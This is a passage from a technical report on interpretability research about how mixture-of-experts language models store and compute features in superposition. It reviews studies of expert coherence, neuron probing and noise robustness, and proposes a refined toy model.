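4. They counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

An expert with a single domain should score 1, and random assignment would give about 16.6. The average score was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B. For example, one expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

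These averages are much closer to random assignment than to a single domain. But a score of 1 is a strict standard, because a subject as broad as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. By this report's calculation, drawing 20 features at random from only 15 of the clusters would give a score of about 11.2, so an expert's topics are wide-ranging but not arbitrary. The figure for random assignment assumes that all clusters are the same size. If some are larger, random assignment would give a lower score, and the experts would be less coherent than they appear in this comparison.

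Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. The second is load balancing, which can split a domain among many experts when training batches are small.

#### Why clean storage and mixed routing are compatible

Chaudhari and colleagues measure overlap in an expert's weights, while Lasy and colleagues measure which features lead the router to choose that expert. The toy measures of overlap would not show whether an expert's features are related. An expert with ten dimensions could store ten unrelated features at right angles, and its superposition score would be zero even though no single topic would describe its inputs. Ten closely related features could also be stored in only three dimensions, where they would overlap.

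The two findings are harder to reconcile once their explanations are included. If every expert stored its features without overlap, there would be no interference to avoid by grouping unrelated topics, so the first explanation assumes that some superposition remains inside the experts. Load balancing could produce mixed experts even without superposition.

### Experts that compute

A toy expert has to reconstruct its input, so any feature the selected experts don't store is missing from the output. A transformer layer adds its output to the token's vector, so a feature that no selected expert uses can still reach later layers. The toy model therefore probably exaggerates the need for several experts to store the same feature.

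Experts in a language model also have to compute new features. Elhage and colleagues studied this in a dense network that had to output the absolute value of each feature. Without superposition, one feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

In networks with 40 neurons trained on 100 features, each neuron handled a single feature when the features were dense. When the features were sparse enough, the networks represented more features than they had neurons and computed approximate absolute values with neurons that responded to several features.

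Superposition can save even more neurons when a network computes combinations of features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) considers the task of checking, for every pair of m on-or-off features, whether both are present. With one neuron per pair, doubling m requires about four times as many neurons. When few features are active, each neuron can instead check whether at least two features in a random subset are present. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain a given pair then gives the answer for that pair. The number of neurons grows as m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling m requires only about 1.6 times as many. This result describes growth for large m and doesn't show that training finds such a solution.

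There are also limits on how far neurons can be shared. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) derives lower bounds on the number of neurons and parameters needed to compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues explain in their survey that, for certain families of on-or-off functions, a network that can compute any function in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the results. A toy model that only copies its inputs may therefore overestimate how many features an expert of a given width can handle.

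It is less clear whether computation would increase or reduce superposition within experts. Errors could matter more when later steps depend on the results, which favours less superposition. But an expert that performs many rarely used operations can do so with far fewer neurons if the operations share them.

### Neurons in trained experts

The toy expert's hidden layer has no neurons in the strict sense, so it can't be used to test whether features align with neurons. Experts in language models usually do have neurons, because they apply an activation function to each hidden value separately. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their dense model, many neurons each represented a single feature, though fewer did as features became sparser. The toy results may therefore understate how easy an expert's neurons are to interpret when superposition is low.

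Herbst and colleagues tested neurons in 12 language models using 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept they did the following:

1. They collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept.
2. For each expert, they kept only the tokens that the router sends to it. Dense layers kept all of them.
3. They selected the neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples, using between one and 64 neurons.
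4. They trained a simple classifier on those neurons and tested it on held-out tokens.
5. They reported the best layer and, for mixture-of-experts models, the best expert.

A single neuron in an expert was often almost as good as 64 neurons, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B also outperformed the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. The advantage was smaller in Mixtral-8x7B, which activates a quarter of its experts, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%.

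The probing result matches the toy trend but doesn't confirm its mechanism. In the toy model, superposition falls if fewer features share each dimension of an expert. The probing result could occur even if just as many features shared each dimension. Suppose a neuron has large weights for both brackets and spices, but the router never sends tokens about spices to its expert. The neuron would look dedicated to brackets in the probing test, although its weights still hold both features.

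The test design may also favour experts. Choosing the best expert gives OLMoE-1B-7B 64 chances per layer, compared with one for a dense model. Models with sparser routing often have more experts, so this could contribute to the trend. Filtering the tokens can also change the share that are examples of the concept. This matters because the study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of the classifier's detections that are correct with the share of examples it finds. If 90% of an expert's tokens are examples and the data is not rebalanced, a classifier that labels every token as an example has an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data (this report's calculation).

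In a newer study, *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) avoided the problem with F1 scores by using balanced accuracy, which gives that classifier 50% whatever the mix of tokens. They tested 20 concepts related to user preferences, such as a formal or casual style, and experts again did better than dense layers of models with similar numbers of active parameters, even with a single neuron. But they also chose the best expert by its accuracy on the test data. Mixtral was an exception on a separate measure of how cleanly the features learned for personalisation separate from those of the original model.

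### Filtering out noise

Sparse activation can also limit interference without changing how an expert stores its features. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) analyses a linear prediction task whose input has several blocks. Only one block carries a signal at a time, but every block contains noise. The paper compares a dense model with a mixture of experts that has the same total number of parameters. The dense model receives all the blocks, while each expert receives only its own.

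The simplest case shows how this helps. Suppose that there are N equally common blocks with one number each, that the signal has variance s, and that the noise in each block has variance σ². The target is the signal itself. In this case, the general formulas of Sun and colleagues give the lowest possible errors as

experts: σ²s / (s + σ²)

dense model: σ²s / (s/N + σ²)

With N = 10, s = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the error is 0.09 for the experts and 0.5 for the dense model (calculated for this report). The dense model adds up noise from all ten blocks when reading one signal. It can reduce the noise only by shrinking all its weights, which weakens the signal too.

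If the noise stands for interference already in the token's vector, an expert can avoid much of it by ignoring directions irrelevant to its inputs. This could partly offset the disadvantage of compressed input. But real interference depends on which features are active, whereas the noise in the theory is random and independent of the signal.

The theory also assumes that the router nearly always chooses the right expert. Sun and colleagues show that a classifier with curved boundaries can do this for their data, but routers in language models are usually linear. When noise sends an input to the wrong expert, the dense model can perform better.

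Experiments support the basic effect. When Sun and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of irrelevant signal into all the blocks, the experts' accuracy fell from 70% to 66%, and the dense model's from 61% to 57%. They told the model which expert to use, so this experiment tested the experts but not the router. They also compared two image classifiers that were about equally accurate on clean images. Under the heaviest noise, the mixture-of-experts model was right 60% of the time and the dense model 47%. However, the mixture-of-experts model also received higher-resolution images, which could account for some of the difference.

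### A more realistic toy model

A better toy model would still use known features but change the three assumptions about routing, correlation and copying. First, a matrix A would compress the features into a vector z = Ax with fewer dimensions, and both the router and the experts would receive only z. The output would be

y = Σₑ gₑ(z) Uᵉ ReLU(Vᵉz + cᵉ) + b

where the sum runs over the selected experts, gₑ is the original softmax share, Vᵉ and Uᵉ are the weights into and out of expert e's neurons, and cᵉ and b are biases. The ReLU gives each expert real neurons.

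The features would come in bundles. Some bundles would often occur together, and others never would. The network would have to report, for each of many chosen pairs of features, whether both are present, so it could not solve the task by copying its input. Some pairs would lie within one bundle, and others would be split between two bundles that sometimes occur together.

Varying the three assumptions separately would make the results easier to interpret than changing them all at once. The router's input can be compressed or uncompressed, the features can be correlated or independent, and the task can be computing or copying, which gives eight combinations. Training all eight with k = 1 and k = 2, alongside dense models with the same number of active neurons, would show which assumption matters most. If the calculations for pairs of features carry over, experts should hold whole bundles when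 k = 1 and split them more often when k = 2. The word data that Prieto and colleagues used could then replace the artificial bundles, since its features are also known.

Such a model could also resolve the main uncertainty about the probing results. After training, researchers could run each expert on all inputs and then on only those the router sends it, and compare which features each neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to one feature in both cases, the expert stores that feature cleanly. If it responds to one feature on the routed inputs but several on the full set, the router has separated features that still overlap in the expert's weights.
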